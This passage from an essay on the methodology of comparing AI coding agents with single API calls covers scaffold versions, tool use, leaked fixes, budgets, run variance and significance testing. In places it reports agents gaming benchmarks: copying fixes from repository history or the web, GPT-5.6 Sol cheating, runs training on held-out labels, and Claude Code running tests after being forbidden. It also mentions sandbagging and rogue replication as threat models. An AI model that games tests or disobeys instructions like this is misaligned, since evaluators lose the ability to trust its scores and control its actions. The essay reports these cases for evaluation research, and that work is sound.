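6.8 = −3.2 (scaffold, measured on the old version) + 10.0 (training, measured in Claude Code)

The same scaffold change raised the score by 5.2 points with one version of the model and lowered it by 3.2 points with another.

Score gains are also hard to compare across developers. If Claude gains 15 points from API-only access to Claude Code and a GPT model gains 8 from API-only access to Codex, the 7-point difference could mean that Claude benefits more from being an agent, that Claude Code is the better scaffold, or that Anthropic trained its model harder for its own product. Running both models in mini-SWE-agent as well would help separate these explanations. Before attributing a low score there to poor fit between model and scaffold, the evaluator would have to check that the scaffold could read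 the model's tool calls and that the model's patches applied, because a broken connection lowered OpenClaw's score by 52 points with no change in the model or the scaffold.

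## What run logs show about the conditions compared

A comparison assumes that each condition matched its label. A label such as "Claude Opus as an agent, offline" covers the model, the scaffold, the tools and the information available to the agent, and any of these can differ from the label without producing an unusual score. Evaluators can check them in the run log, which records the requests to the model and the agent's actions.

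### Which model answered

Many products let users choose a model by an alias, a short name that the provider can point to another version at any time. Zhang, Chu and Krishnan (2026) found in *Toward Agentic Governance* that "opus" in Claude Code is such an alias, so two evaluators who use it on different days may test different models. On 21 May 2026 it pointed to Opus 4.6, although Opus 4.7 was already available.

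The task in this study was not programming. A model received a forum post and a reply that challenged it, and either wrote an answer or declined to. On a forum about building computers, Claude Code declined 32% of the time under the alias and 7% of the time when the researchers fixed the version at Opus 4.7. They split the 25-point difference into three parts:

- about 2.5 points for the model version;
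- about 12.5 points for the scaffold without its system prompt;
- about 10 points for the system prompt.

This split is very uncertain. The 32% comes from only 40 cases and has a margin of error of about 15 points either way, and the intervals for the three parts overlap. On a second forum site, the two versions hardly differed. The paper's introduction attributes all 25 points to the silent change of version, although in this split the change accounts for only a tenth of them.

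Both figures come from Claude Code with its default system prompt, so the scaffold can add to the difference between the two versions only if it affects them differently. It barely affected Opus 4.7, which declined 8% of the time through the API and 7% in Claude Code. The split therefore implies that the scaffold raised Opus 4.6's rate by more than 20 points, and 40 cases are too few to establish such a large interaction.

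The study has better evidence that model versions matter. Through the API with no scaffold, GPT-5.4 declined 12.6% of the time and GPT-5.5 declined 40.5%. Programming scores may change less between versions, or more gradually. In *Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories*, Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues (2026) ran many models in one scaffold. On SWE-bench Verified, Opus 4.5 and 4.6 differed by only 0.3 points, but Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 differed by 7.8, as large as many of the gaps that people attribute to scaffolds.

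The label "API" is also wrong if the evaluator typed the tasks into a chat website. *API Benchmark Scores Do Not Reliably Transfer to Chatbot Interfaces* (Wang, Baumann and colleagues, 2026) compares responses to identical prompts sent to ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini through their websites and through the API. Across seven systems and nine benchmarks, API scores were 3.4 points higher on average. The team submitted each prompt both ways within seconds, opened a new chat every time and switched off tools where the website allowed it. Adding publicly circulated system prompts or changing the API's settings did not reliably remove the difference.

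Developers don't reveal which model snapshot a chat website uses, so Wang and colleagues could match each system only to the closest documented API name, and part of the 3.4-point difference may come from comparing different models. None of the nine benchmarks tests programming. If the same difference held for code, an evaluator who used a chat website as the single-call baseline would overstate an agent's lead by about 3 points.

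### Which scaffold ran

A name like Claude Code covers hundreds of releases. Ben Sghaier, Li and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Blame the Large Language Model* that four of the five open-source scaffolds they studied put out between 10 and 18 releases a week. Most command-line agents install updates automatically or prompt users to upgrade, so the scaffold can change during an evaluation.

To see what these changes do, the team ran 35 successive releases of Qwen Code with the same Qwen model on its own server. Each release attempted each of 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified twice. Resolve rates ranged from 23% to 39%, with no significant trend. Token use did trend upward, from an average of about 391,000 tokens per task in the first nine releases to about 668,000 in the latest ones. One release used 52% more tokens than its predecessor from the day before and resolved the same share of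 tasks.

Most of the 16-point spread in resolve rate across the 35 releases could be noise, although some releases probably did differ. The two runs of a release agreed on 87.7% of task outcomes. Disagreement on the other 12.3% implies that chance alone would shift a release's score with a standard deviation of about 2.5 points, so 35 identical releases would typically spread over about 10 points. Ben Sghaier and colleagues conclude from the 87.7% agreement that the ups and downs are effects of the releases, which is too strong a conclusion.

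Version 0.0.11 certainly differed from the other releases. A bug severely restricted the agent's tools, so the team excluded it. An evaluator who installed that version would have reported an agent score for something closer to API-only access.

Scores may vary less between releases of a more settled product. DeepSeek's report on its own model, *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026), includes scores from four releases of Claude Code. They range from 68.4% to 69.8% on DeepSWE and from 87.3% to 88.4% on Terminal-Bench.

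Recording a scaffold's release is easy, but it doesn't capture all the conditions of a run. *BC-Bench* (2026), a benchmark for business software, has a public changelog that lists scaffold versions. In March 2026 its maintainers changed the agents' settings to block internet access and extended the time limit, while GitHub Copilot's command-line agent stayed at version 1.0.2. Scores from before and after that change have the same scaffold name and version number but come from different conditions. Settings can also differ between scaffolds. In the scaffold comparison by Dan and colleagues, mini-SWE-agent stopped any command after 30 seconds, while Pi and OpenCode had no such limit.

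### Which tools the agent used

Agents don't always use the tools that an experiment assigns to them. In *The Scaffolding Matters More Than the Interface*, Alier Forment, Casañ Guerrero and colleagues (2026) wanted to compare the cost of reaching GitHub through the Model Context Protocol (MCP) with the cost of reaching it through an ordinary command line. MCP is a standard through which a service offers a model a list of ready-made tools. The task had six steps, including creating a branch, applying a patch and opening a pull request.

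In a preliminary experiment, the researchers attached GitHub's MCP tools in 21 runs and then looked at what the agents had called:

- six runs used only the MCP tools;
- six used only shell commands;
- six used both;
- three called no tools at all;
- four sent requests directly to GitHub's web API.

These counts add up to 25, so some runs apparently belong to two groups. Still, at most a minority of runs matched their label. Naming the assigned tools in the prompt and telling the agent to use them made little difference.

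Agents kept to their assigned tools more often when the alternative was removed. In the main experiment, the agent's shell had no GitHub login in the MCP condition, and the command-line condition had no MCP tools. All 25 command-line runs with usable records used only the command line. Of the 17 MCP runs with records, 11 used only the MCP tools, four also used other tools, and two never called an MCP tool. Claude Code likewise kept trying to run tests after Lin and colleagues had forbidden it.

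When agents ignore an assignment, the experiment has two different effects to report: the effect of offering the tool, and the effect of using it. Medical statisticians call the first one the intention-to-treat effect. Suppose an evaluator gives an agent a debugger, and it uses the debugger on 30 of 100 tasks:

| | Solved without a debugger available | Solved with one available |
|---|---|---|
| The 30 tasks where the agent uses it | 9 (30%) | 12 (40%) |
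| The other 70 tasks | 41 (59%) | 41 (59%) |
| All 100 tasks | 50 | 53 |

Offering the agent a debugger adds 3 points to its overall score, and using it adds 10 points on the tasks where the agent chooses to. The agent used the debugger on harder tasks, so among runs where one was available, those that used it scored 40% and those that didn't scored 59%. Comparing only these runs would wrongly suggest that debuggers do harm.

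The evaluator usually can't see the top row of the table, because nobody knows on which tasks an agent without a debugger would have used one. But the effect of use can be estimated by dividing:

effect of use = effect of the offer ÷ share of tasks with use = 3 ÷ 0.3 = 10 points

This works only if an unused tool has no effect on the run. Unused MCP tools still add to the cost, because most scaffolds in the study sent all 44 of GitHub's tool descriptions with every request. The descriptions also take up space in the context window, so they could conceivably affect whether the agent succeeds.

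A model with API-only access can't run code, but an agent with a shell may never run any either. The score gap therefore measures the effect of making the environment available, which is the effect that matters to someone deciding whether to switch to an agent. If the benefit comes only from tasks where the agent runs code, the gap understates the effect of running code on those tasks.

How much an agent uses a tool also depends on the scaffold. *Interpreting Coding Agents Through Their Behavioral Trajectories* (2026) reports that Opus 4.7 used the scaffold's own editing tool less in a scaffold resembling SWE-agent than in Claude Code (37.0% against 92.4%), and wrote to files through the shell more often. Both scaffolds had an editing tool, so recording only whether one was available would miss most of this difference.

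### Tools that were attached but broken

A tool can also fail silently. In one of Alier Forment and colleagues' configurations, a formatting mistake sent the MCP server the name of a password variable instead of the password, so GitHub refused every call. The run still looked normal because the agent called the tools, finished part of the task and spent a plausible amount of money. The agent mentioned the unexpanded variable only in its closing message. After the researchers fixed the mistake, the configuration completed the task in all three runs. The share of MCP spending that produced no finished work fell from above 40% to 12.9%.

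Zhang, Chu and Krishnan had a similar problem with Claude Code. They started too many runs at once, so the provider rejected many requests, and their software recorded the rejections as the model declining to reply. In part of the data, 82% of calls were errors. Running the calls almost one at a time brought the error rate below 2%.

Faults like these matter for API-only comparisons because an agent run can fail at many more points than a single API call. Rerunning broken runs is reasonable if the evaluator looks for faults in both conditions. An evaluator who investigates only disappointing agent scores will fix faults that lowered the agent's score but miss those that lowered the single call's score.

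### Agents that looked up the answer

In Liu and Han's early runs with web access, the agent fetched the published fix in 312 of 439 attempts (71%) with DeepSeek and Qwen models. In 152 of these, it had searched for the task's own issue or pull request number. The Claude models did this in four of 445 attempts.

Among the scored DeepSeek and Qwen attempts, 96% of those that fetched the fix passed, compared with 71% of those that never used the network. The agents chose when to search, so the 25-point difference doesn't cleanly measure how much looking up the fix helped. But it was clearly large enough to make the scores unusable as a measure of bug fixing. Liu and Han discarded the scores and blocked web access at the network level instead of forbidding it in the prompt.

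A model without internet access can still find the fix if the container holds the repository's later history, as the original SWE-bench Pro containers did. Gupta and colleagues measured how much this affects resolve rates on the benchmark's public tasks. They ran each model five times per task in the original containers, without internet access, and then in containers with the same files but no later history. The table shows some of the results.

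| Model | Original containers | Later history removed | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-Coder Next | 57.8% | 43.4% | 14.4 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 57.5% | 50.6% | 6.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53.7% | 50.0% | 3.7 |
| GPT-5.4 | 59.9% | 56.6% | 3.3 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 54.6% | 53.7% | 0.9 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 54.0% | 54.5% | −0.5 |

The largest inflation reported in the introduction is 6.9 points, but the result for Qwen3-Coder Next is twice that. Most other models' scores hardly change. Among the 13 models outside the Qwen family, Opus 4.6 drops from third to eighth, and from 3 points above Opus 4.5 to 3 points below it. Opus 4.5's score changes so little that later history probably explains little of the spread in its published SWE-bench Pro scores.

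Gupta and colleagues also searched the logs for successful runs in which the agent had opened the exact commit containing the fix. For Opus 4.6, such runs were 4.7% of attempts, less than the 6.9 points it lost, because an agent can also find the fix through other commands or in neighbouring commits. For GPT-5.4, they were 5.3%, more than the 3.3 points it lost, so it would probably have solved some of those tasks without seeing the fix. Counting suspicious commands is therefore a poor substitute for rerunning the tasks in clean containers.

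The scaffold's prompt can greatly increase the leak's effect on scores. Qwen3.6-27B resolved 66.8% of the tasks in the original containers when told to inspect the history before editing. With its normal prompt, it resolved 51.4% there and 49.7% in the clean containers. Reading a file's history is good programming practice, so a scaffold's developers could easily include such an instruction without meaning to exploit the leak. Swapping scaffolds in leaky containers would then measure how strongly each prompt encourages the agent to look at the history.

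Other benchmarks have also left later commits where agents could find them. Zheng and colleagues found such commits in the containers of SWE-bench Multilingual, because the software that built the containers had removed them only from the Python projects. After they removed the remaining commits, none of the eight models they tested in OpenClaw scored higher. Opus 4.7 lost 8 points, Kimi 2.6 lost 5 and Qwen 3.6-flash lost 2. *Automated Transcript Analysis for Detecting Flaws in Agentic Benchmarks* (2026) describes a run on SWE-bench Verified in which Sonnet 4.6 found the fix in the history, identified it as missing from the current code, and copied it, including its comments.

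An agent that looks up code during a task isn't always cheating. In *SWE-Journey* (2026), GPT-5.6 Sol fetched a published module for the automation tool Ansible and copied it in unchanged, as matching file fingerprints confirm. On another task, it read newer matplotlib code as a reference for a feature invented for the benchmark, so there was no finished answer to copy. Programmers routinely use existing code as a reference. Whether to allow this depends on what the score is for, but a rule that bans copying answers and permits reading related code would require someone to read the logs.

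The simplest way to stop a repository's history from leaking fixes is to delete all of it. In *On the Reliability of LLM-Based Vulnerability Patching Benchmarks* (2026), an agent with the full history found the fix for a security bug with a single search for the issue number. The default set-up now gives agents a repository with only one commit, which also removes older commits that could legitimately help explain the bug. *SWE-Time* (2026) more carefully keeps the history up to a cutoff date chosen for each task.

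### Looking up a fix and remembering it

Because a single call can't look anything up, retrieved fixes raise only the agent's score and widen the gap. Memorised fixes can raise both scores, because the model has the same weights in both conditions. Suppose a model honestly solves 50 of 100 tasks by API and 60 as an agent:

| | API-only | Agent | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| No leaks | 50 | 60 | 10 |
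| The agent looks up fixes for 8 tasks it would have failed | 50 | 68 | 18 |
| The model remembers the fixes for 20 tasks | 60 | 68 | 8 |

In the last row, the model solves all 20 remembered tasks both through the API and as an agent. Without the leak, it would have solved 10 through the API and 12 as an agent, so the leak makes the gap slightly too small. The other kind of leak also gives the agent a score of 68, but it makes the gap much too large.

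What a model remembers about a task can widen the gap or shrink it. If the model remembers only which function was faulty, an agent can open the right file and work out the rest, while a single call may have a prompt that lacks the file. If the prompt does contain the file, the memory might help the single call more, because the agent would have found the function anyway.

Retrieved fixes and memorised fixes need separate remedies. Clean containers and a blocked network stop an agent from looking up a fix, but the model may still remember one from training. Using bugs that maintainers fixed after the model was trained rules out memorised fixes, but an agent can still look up a fix if it is in the container or online.

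For one project, *Multi-step SWE* (2026) measures the share of an agent's added lines that appear word for word in the original project's source code, excluding trivial lines such as comments and lone brackets. A high share could mean that the agent found the code or that the model remembered it, and the run log is needed to tell which. With API-only access, the model has no source code to search, so a long word-for-word match with code that wasn't in the prompt is good evidence of memory. Researchers can therefore check how many of an agent's copied fixes the model could have produced without looking by running the same tasks with a single call, which takes little compute.

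## Unequal budgets and variation between runs

Even if both conditions matched their labels in the logs, the agent may have scored higher because it used a far larger budget or because one of its runs happened to go well. Researchers need a better API-only baseline to correct for the budget difference, and more tasks or runs to rule out luck.

### What an agent spends

In *How Do AI Agents Spend Your Money?* (2026), Bai, Huang and colleagues ran eight models four times each on SWE-bench Verified in OpenHands. The average task used about 3,500 times as many tokens as a typical single-response question about code. Those questions came from another dataset and had short prompts, so the ratio is smaller when an agent and a single call attempt the same bug. An agent run of 2 million tokens uses roughly 70 times as many as a single call with 27,000 tokens of retrieved files. Most of an agent's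 tokens are input.

The extra tokens don't reliably improve results. When Bai and colleagues ranked the four runs of each task by cost, accuracy rose modestly from the cheapest run to the next and then levelled off. In the expensive runs, the agent often viewed and edited the same files repeatedly. *BeyondSWE* (2026) reports a similar pattern across configurations, with many long runs going into noisy searches and failed repairs. But the agents in both studies decided how many tokens to use, so these results don't show how a bigger budget, set in advance, would affect success.

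### Several API-only attempts and a way to choose

The simplest way to give API-only access a bigger budget is to call the model several times. If each independent attempt at a task succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds (pass@k) is

1 − (1 − p)^k

With p = 50% and three attempts, this is 1 − 0.5³ = 87.5%. The score reaches 87.5% only if something picks out a correct answer whenever there is one:

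| How the evaluator chooses one of the three answers | Score |
|---|---|
| At random | 50% |
| The first to pass a test that accepts every correct answer and half of the wrong ones | 66% |
| By running the hidden tests on all three | 87.5% |

The second row is the fairest baseline, because an agent can also run imperfect tests. The first row doesn't use the extra attempts, and the last row, pass@3, is too generous.

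The 87.5% also assumes that the model has a 50% chance of solving each task. If it always solves half of the tasks and never solves the other half, its resolve rate stays at 50% no matter how many attempts it gets. Real benchmarks fall between these two cases. In *SWE-agent* (2024), a GPT-4 agent resolved 17.9% of SWE-bench Lite per run, and 32.7% of the tasks at least once in six runs. If all tasks had been equally hard for it, it would have resolved about 69% at least once.

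The practice of comparing agents with repeated calls at known cost goes back to *AI Agents That Matter* (Kapoor, Stroebl and colleagues, 2024). It compared three agents that had high published scores on HumanEval, a benchmark of 164 short Python functions, with much simpler methods. One of these methods called GPT-4 up to five times, slightly raising the temperature (the setting that controls how random the output is) with each call, and stopped as soon as the code passed the example tests in the problem description. Its accuracy was not significantly different from the best agent's. Two of the agents, Reflexion and LDB, cost over 50% more than this method, and the third, LATS, cost over 50 times more.

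This baseline runs code, but only to decide when to stop. The comparison suggests that the agents' debugging and reflection added little beyond what repeated attempts and a good test provide. Kapoor and colleagues note that results might differ on harder tasks such as SWE-bench. One reason is that HumanEval's problems come with example tests, whereas a bug report often comes without a test that shows whether a fix is correct.

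A poor selection rule can make extra attempts useless. *What Drives Recovery in Agentic Text-to-Cypher?* (2026) tests models on writing Cypher, a language for querying graph databases. The researchers sampled three queries and took the first one that returned anything, using the same budget as an agent that corrected its own queries. With this method, GPT-4o scored 0.467 on overlap with a reference, compared with 0.527 for one ordinary call and 0.542 for the agent. The first query usually returned something, so the second and third rarely mattered. The drop probably came mainly from the higher temperature the researchers used to get varied samples.

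### Equal cost on programming contests

Dong and Shigida (2026) ran the most direct test at equal cost in *When Independent Sampling Outperforms Agentic Reasoning*. They gave several models 216 problems from Codeforces, a programming contest site, with a budget of $2 per problem. They spent the budget on separate API calls, on one run in a version of SWE-agent, or on three SWE-agent runs with a third of the budget each. Separate calls solved the most problems at every level of spending, for every model and in all three difficulty divisions. They also solved the most when the limit was 50 model calls instead of $2.

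The selection rule helped the repeated calls a great deal. A problem counted as solved if the Codeforces judge accepted any of the answers, so the API-only condition could submit dozens of answers while a single agent run produced one final solution. The rule is fairly realistic for Codeforces, where contestants can also resubmit. It is less realistic for bug fixes, because a maintainer who receives 40 different patches for one bug has no such judge to identify a correct one.

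Dong and Shigida also derive a rule for spending a fixed budget on one problem. If a method succeeds with probability p and costs c per attempt, the best method to repeat is the one with the highest value of

−ln(1 − p) / c

The logarithm appears because k independent attempts all fail with probability (1 − p)^k, so each attempt lowers the logarithm of the failure rate by the same amount. Suppose a call costs $0.10 and succeeds 30% of the time, while an agent run costs $1 and succeeds 90% of the time. Dividing −ln(1 − p) by cost gives 3.6 per dollar for the calls and 2.3 for the agent, so the calls are the better purchase. For $1, you can make ten calls, and at least one will succeed 97% of the time.

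The rule holds for one problem with a fixed chance of success, but it can fail for a whole benchmark. Suppose the call succeeds 60% of the time on half of the tasks and never on the other half. Its average success rate is still 30%, but ten calls solve only 50% of the tasks, far below the agent's 90%. Bug fixing probably resembles this second case, because a call whose prompt lacks the faulty file will usually fail however often the evaluator repeats it. Dong and Shigida accept that agents are valuable in software engineering, where a model has to explore a codebase, and limit their conclusion to self-contained problems.

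### Cost figures and what they rank

Comparing agents at equal cost requires accurate cost figures. Srinivasan and Menzies (2026), in *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks*, recalculated the cost of 333 agent runs on the Holistic Agent Leaderboard from token logs. The typical published figure was right, but one run listed at $489 had cost about $42, apparently because the logs counted cached tokens twice (cached tokens are input that the provider has recently processed and stored, and for which it charges much less). The published costs of sixteen other runs were based on an old price for OpenAI's o3, five times the later price.

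Caching can also make the same work cost very different amounts in two scaffolds. In *Identical Runs, Different Results*, Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka (2026) priced one job on one model at $0.08 per run in a scaffold called pi and $1.86 in Claude Code, mostly because far less of Claude Code's input came from the cache. Evaluators who match budgets in dollars should also publish the token counts, with cached input listed separately, and the date of the price list.

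Even with good cost figures, the winner depends on what the evaluator ranks. Chi, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Matters*, ran seven models in four command-line agents on 30 tasks, once each. These four configurations include the leader on every measure:

| Configuration | Tasks passed, of 30 | Cost per task passed | Combined score |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.1 in Qwen Code | 18 | $0.63 | 0.437 |
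| Gemini 3.5 Flash in Codex CLI | 18 | $2.01 | 0.273 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus in Codex CLI | 12 | $0.07 | 0.393 |
| Qwen3.6-Plus in Kimi Code CLI | 16 | $0.20 | 0.525 |

The combined score is a weighted average of the quality of the work (60%) and the quality achieved within a series of cost limits (40%), reduced by a percentage for expensive runs that achieved nothing. The weights are a matter of judgement. The same configuration ranks first if quality counts for anything from 40% to 80%, but a different one ranks first if the cost limits are left out.

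The differences in cost are much more reliable than the differences in passes. Cost per passed task runs from $0.07 to $12 across the 28 configurations, while passes run from 9 to 18 out of 30, and three configurations are only one task behind the leaders. Sixteen of the configurations also attempted a larger set of 80 tasks, where DeepSeek-V4-Pro in Kimi Code CLI passed the most, although it had been two tasks behind GLM-5.1 in Qwen Code on the smaller set. Only one of the 30 tasks is in the software and systems category, so the grid is weak evidence about which configuration is best for software engineering. The grid also has no API-only condition, but in such a table a single call could easily have the lowest cost per passed task and still pass fewer tasks than other configurations.

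### Ten runs of one configuration

In *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus measured how much scores vary between runs of the same configuration. They ran each combination of three models, two scaffolds and two temperatures ten times on all 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified. The gap between the best and worst of the ten runs ranged from 2.2 to 6.0 points across configurations, and the standard deviation was typically 1.5 points.

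Qwen3-32B's score in one scaffold still ranged from 19.8% to 25.2% with the temperature set to zero, which in theory removes the randomness. Small numerical differences in how servers process requests can change a word, and an agent's later steps build on the earlier ones. In two runs on a Django task at temperature zero, the model wrote the same first 93 tokens and then phrased its next thought slightly differently. In one run, it then searched a single file and put the new code in the wrong place. In the other, it searched the whole directory and solved the task.

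If the scores of two configurations each have a standard deviation of s points, an evaluator needs about 16s²/g² runs of each to have an 80% chance of detecting a g-point difference at the usual 5% significance level. With s = 1.5, detecting a 2-point difference takes nine runs of each configuration, and detecting a 1-point difference takes 36.

Those counts are for 500 tasks. On 100 similar tasks, the standard deviation would be √5 times as large, or about 3.4 points. The gap between two single runs would have a standard deviation of 4.7 points, so two identical configurations would often score 5 points apart.

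### Fifty-two runs on one task

Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka studied variation on a single task in much more depth, with 584 runs. The agent had to improve a working program that predicts which flights will leave late. The score was the chance that the program ranks a random late flight above a random on-time one, measured on a million flights the agent never saw.

In the main experiment, three scaffolds ran with two models, 52 times each. The average scores of the six configurations were within 0.0095 of each other, while the runs of a typical configuration had a standard deviation of 0.0107. In a comparison of two scaffolds on the same model with three runs each, the worse one would have come out ahead 28 to 44% of the time. Telling the scaffolds apart reliably would take 39 to 113 runs of each, depending on the model.

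The same variation makes repeated attempts useful when there is a good way to choose among them. Here there was, because the agent had labelled flights for checking its work, and results on those almost perfectly predicted results on the hidden ones. Taking the best of three attempts raised the median score by 0.0081, nearly as much as switching to a larger model raised the average (0.0091).

But picking the highest score also favours cheating. Ten of the 312 runs in the main experiment, including the seven with the highest scores, broke the rules about data, for example by training on the labelled flights meant only for checking. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka rejected such runs before choosing the best. An evaluator who reports the best of several agent runs should do the same, since anything that inflates a few scores will affect the highest score far more than the average.

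### The machine under the agent

Some differences between runs come from the hardware and don't average out. Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (February 2026) describes an experiment with one Claude model in one scaffold on Terminal-Bench 2.0. Anthropic changed only how much memory and processing power the containers could use, in six steps from the benchmark's recommended amounts to no limit. The score rose by 6 points from the tightest setting to the loosest.

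As resources increased to three times the recommended amount, fewer containers crashed and infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 2.1% of tasks, but the score barely changed because most of the crashed runs would have failed anyway. Beyond that point, the score rose faster than errors fell because the agent could use approaches that need a lot of memory. On one statistical task, for example, some models start by installing a large set of Python packages. Under a tight limit, the container runs out of memory before the agent has written any of its solution.

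SWE-bench needs fewer computing resources. In a test that ran 227 of its tasks ten times each, scores were 1.54 points higher with five times the memory. Anthropic advises scepticism about leads of less than 3 points unless the evaluators have documented and matched their set-ups.

With a single API call, nothing runs in a container until the hidden tests, so the machine affects almost only the agent's score. An evaluator with small containers will get a smaller gap than one with large containers, and reruns on the same machines will repeat the error.

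### Testing a gap on 100 tasks

Suppose one model attempts 100 tasks, once by API and once as an agent:

| | Solved by API | Failed by API |
|---|---|---|
| Solved as an agent | 45 | 12 |
| Failed as an agent | 5 | 38 |

The agent solves 57 tasks and the API-only model solves 50, a gap of 7 points. The 83 tasks with the same result in both conditions provide no evidence about which condition is better. McNemar's test, which dates from 1947, therefore uses only the other 17. If the two conditions were equally good, each of these tasks would be as likely to favour one as the other, like a coin toss. The chance of five or fewer heads in 17 tosses is

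(1 + 17 + 136 + 680 + 2,380 + 6,188) / 2¹⁷ = 9,402 / 131,072 ≈ 0.072

Doubling this, to allow for an equally uneven split in the other direction, gives an exact two-sided p-value of about 0.14. Chance would produce a split this uneven about one time in seven, so the result doesn't establish that the agent is better. The 95% interval for the gap runs from about −1 to +15 points, so the result doesn't show that the two are equal either.

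The exact test is a little conservative. Calculations in *The McNemar test for binary matched-pairs data* (2013) show that two approximate versions detect real differences more often. Here, those versions give p-values of about 0.10 and 0.09, which lead to the same conclusion.

If one of the five tasks had gone to the agent instead, the split would have been 13 to 4, with a p-value of 0.049. A rerun can easily change the result of one task, so a p-value just below 0.05 from a single pair of runs is weak evidence.

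Pairing the results by task makes the interval for the score gap much narrower. An evaluator who treated 57% and 50% as two independent samples would get an interval of about 14 points either way instead of 8.

A small benchmark can't settle small gaps. To reach significance, the exact test needs at least six disagreements, all in the same direction, because five give a p-value of 0.0625. *Consistency Is Not Correction* (2026) notes that this is a gap of 10 points in its own 60-task experiment. Srinivasan and Menzies compared 34 agent runs on 48 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, where the smallest gap that can be significant is 12.5 points. After they corrected for the number of comparisons, 40% of the pairs had no clear winner. One run that cost $34 scored 14.6 points below the leader, which cost $171. Even that difference was not significant, though the leader may well be better.

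### How many tasks would settle it

Kotawala (2026), in *Resolution Diagnostics for Paired LLM Evaluation*, gives a standard formula for the number of tasks that a paired comparison needs. Written in terms of the gap g and the share d of tasks on which the two conditions disagree, it is

N = (1.96 + 0.84)² × (d − g²) / g²

The 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and the 0.84 to an 80% chance of detecting the gap. With g = 0.07 and d = 0.17,

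N = 7.84 × 0.1651 / 0.0049 ≈ 265 tasks

The same approximation gives the chance of detecting a true 7-point gap with other numbers of tasks:

| Tasks | Chance of a significant result |
|---|---|
| 100 | 41% |
| 200 | 68% |
| 265 | 80% |
| 500 | 97% |

The exact test needs slightly more tasks. The 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified would be more than enough to detect a gap of 7 points, but detecting a gap of 3 points with the same rate of disagreement would take nearly 1,500. The true gap may be smaller than the 7 points observed in the first experiment, so it is safer to plan for the smallest gap that would change a decision.

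Several popular sample-size calculators, including G\*Power, report the number of tasks for each of two independent groups. Kotawala warns that users commonly shrink this number to allow for pairing, which leaves them with only about half the tasks they need.

An evaluator who has only 100 tasks can run each one several times. Suppose that unchanged reruns flip the result on 13% of the tasks in each condition, as Liu and Han found for agents on hard tasks. Then nearly 80% of the variance in the task-by-task differences is run-to-run noise. Averaging three runs per condition removes two thirds of that noise and raises the chance of detecting a 7-point gap from 41% to about 71%. Each task now has a success rate instead of a single result, so a paired t-test on the differences replaces McNemar's test. The repeated runs total 300 per condition, whereas 265 new tasks with one run each give an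 80% chance of detecting the gap, so new tasks are a better use of runs if they are available.

These calculations all treat the tasks as independent, but bugs from one project tend to be easy or hard for the same configurations. As a result, 265 tasks from a few projects provide less information than 265 from many. When Kotawala allowed for similar groupings on a question-answering benchmark, the number of neighbouring ranks too close to distinguish rose from four to six out of nine. Django supplies almost half of SWE-bench Verified, so an evaluator should at least check whether the gap also appears in the other projects.

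## Capability estimates and the choice of scaffold

With enough tasks and reruns, an evaluator can establish how well a model does in one scaffold. Safety evaluators and forecasters want to know what the model could do for someone who tried hard to get the most out of it, which is harder to establish. They use the term "elicitation" for this effort.

Guidelines from METR (2024), a non-profit that tests leading models, give three reasons to evaluate a model with a strong set-up. Someone may steal or download the model and modify it. Users of a widely available model will try many prompts and tools, and it is hard to predict the most that the cleverest will achieve. A developer could tune a model to fail a particular evaluation while keeping most of its underlying ability. In all three cases, a low score from a weak set-up makes the model look safer than it is.

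METR usually reports its own agent scores as time horizons. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines the 50% horizon as the length of task, measured by how long a human expert needs, at which the model should succeed half the time. METR estimated a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes for OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max and judged the model a low-risk improvement on its predecessor. It considered two threats, the automation of AI research and "rogue replication", in which a model copies itself and runs outside anyone's control. Forecasters extend the trend in such horizons to future models. If a poor scaffold lowers the scores, both the risk judgment and the forecast are based on capability estimates that are too low.

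### Three quantities

"What the model can do" may refer to any of three quantities:

| Quantity | What estimates it | Who needs it |
|---|---|---|
| Performance without tools | A single-call test | Someone who will use the model through single API calls |
| Best performance anyone can elicit | The best clean result from serious attempts in several scaffolds, as a lower bound | Safety evaluators and forecasters |
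| Performance of the product as sold | A test of the pinned product, used the way customers use it | Buyers |

Write E(m) for the best score that any set-up could get from model m within a stated budget. The possible set-ups include a single call and every scaffold that somebody could build, not only those that exist. For any scaffold k,

Y(m, agent, k) ≤ E(m)

and therefore

E(m) − Y(m, API) ≥ Y(m, agent, k) − Y(m, API)

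If a model scores 50% by API and 60% in one scaffold, elicitation can add at least 10 points to its API score. It might add 30, but this test doesn't show whether it would. Lower bounds also can't rank two models, because a model with a bound of 60% may have a lower maximum than one with a bound of 55% whose evaluator put less effort into elicitation. Gringras and Salahshoor argue in *Frontier Lag* (2026) that a capability claim describes only a test configuration unless it explains how the capability was elicited.

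The inequality holds for true averages, so a lucky run can exceed E(m), as can a run in which the agent looked up the answer. METR (2026) detected more cheating by GPT-5.6 Sol than by any other public model it had tested in its ReAct scaffold. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, the estimated time horizon ranged from 11.3 hours to more than 270, depending on how METR treated the cheating, and METR considered none of these figures reliable. If all the cheating were caught, counting every cheating run as a failure would in principle preserve the lower bound, since the model might have solved some of those tasks honestly.

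METR's guidelines sort failures to get closer to E(m). "Spurious" failures, such as a bug that cuts off the instructions, have an easy fix that would work on almost any task. The evaluator may repair them or even count the run as a success. A patch that fails only because of its line numbers would probably qualify. "Real" failures, such as faulty reasoning about a difficult concept, still count as failures if good-faith efforts on a separate set of tasks haven't removed them. Trade-offs, such as an agent checking every step until it runs out of tokens, fall in between, since a fix for one task may hurt performance on another. METR describes these categories as reasoned guesses that it had not tested experimentally.

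No amount of sorting provides an upper bound on capability. The guidelines therefore ask evaluators to declare that they know of no easy way to improve the score dramatically, and suggest that another team try to improve it. Some developers also add a safety buffer. Anthropic's 2023 policy, for example, counted a task as passed if the model succeeded in 10% of attempts.

### Scaffold gains as training compute

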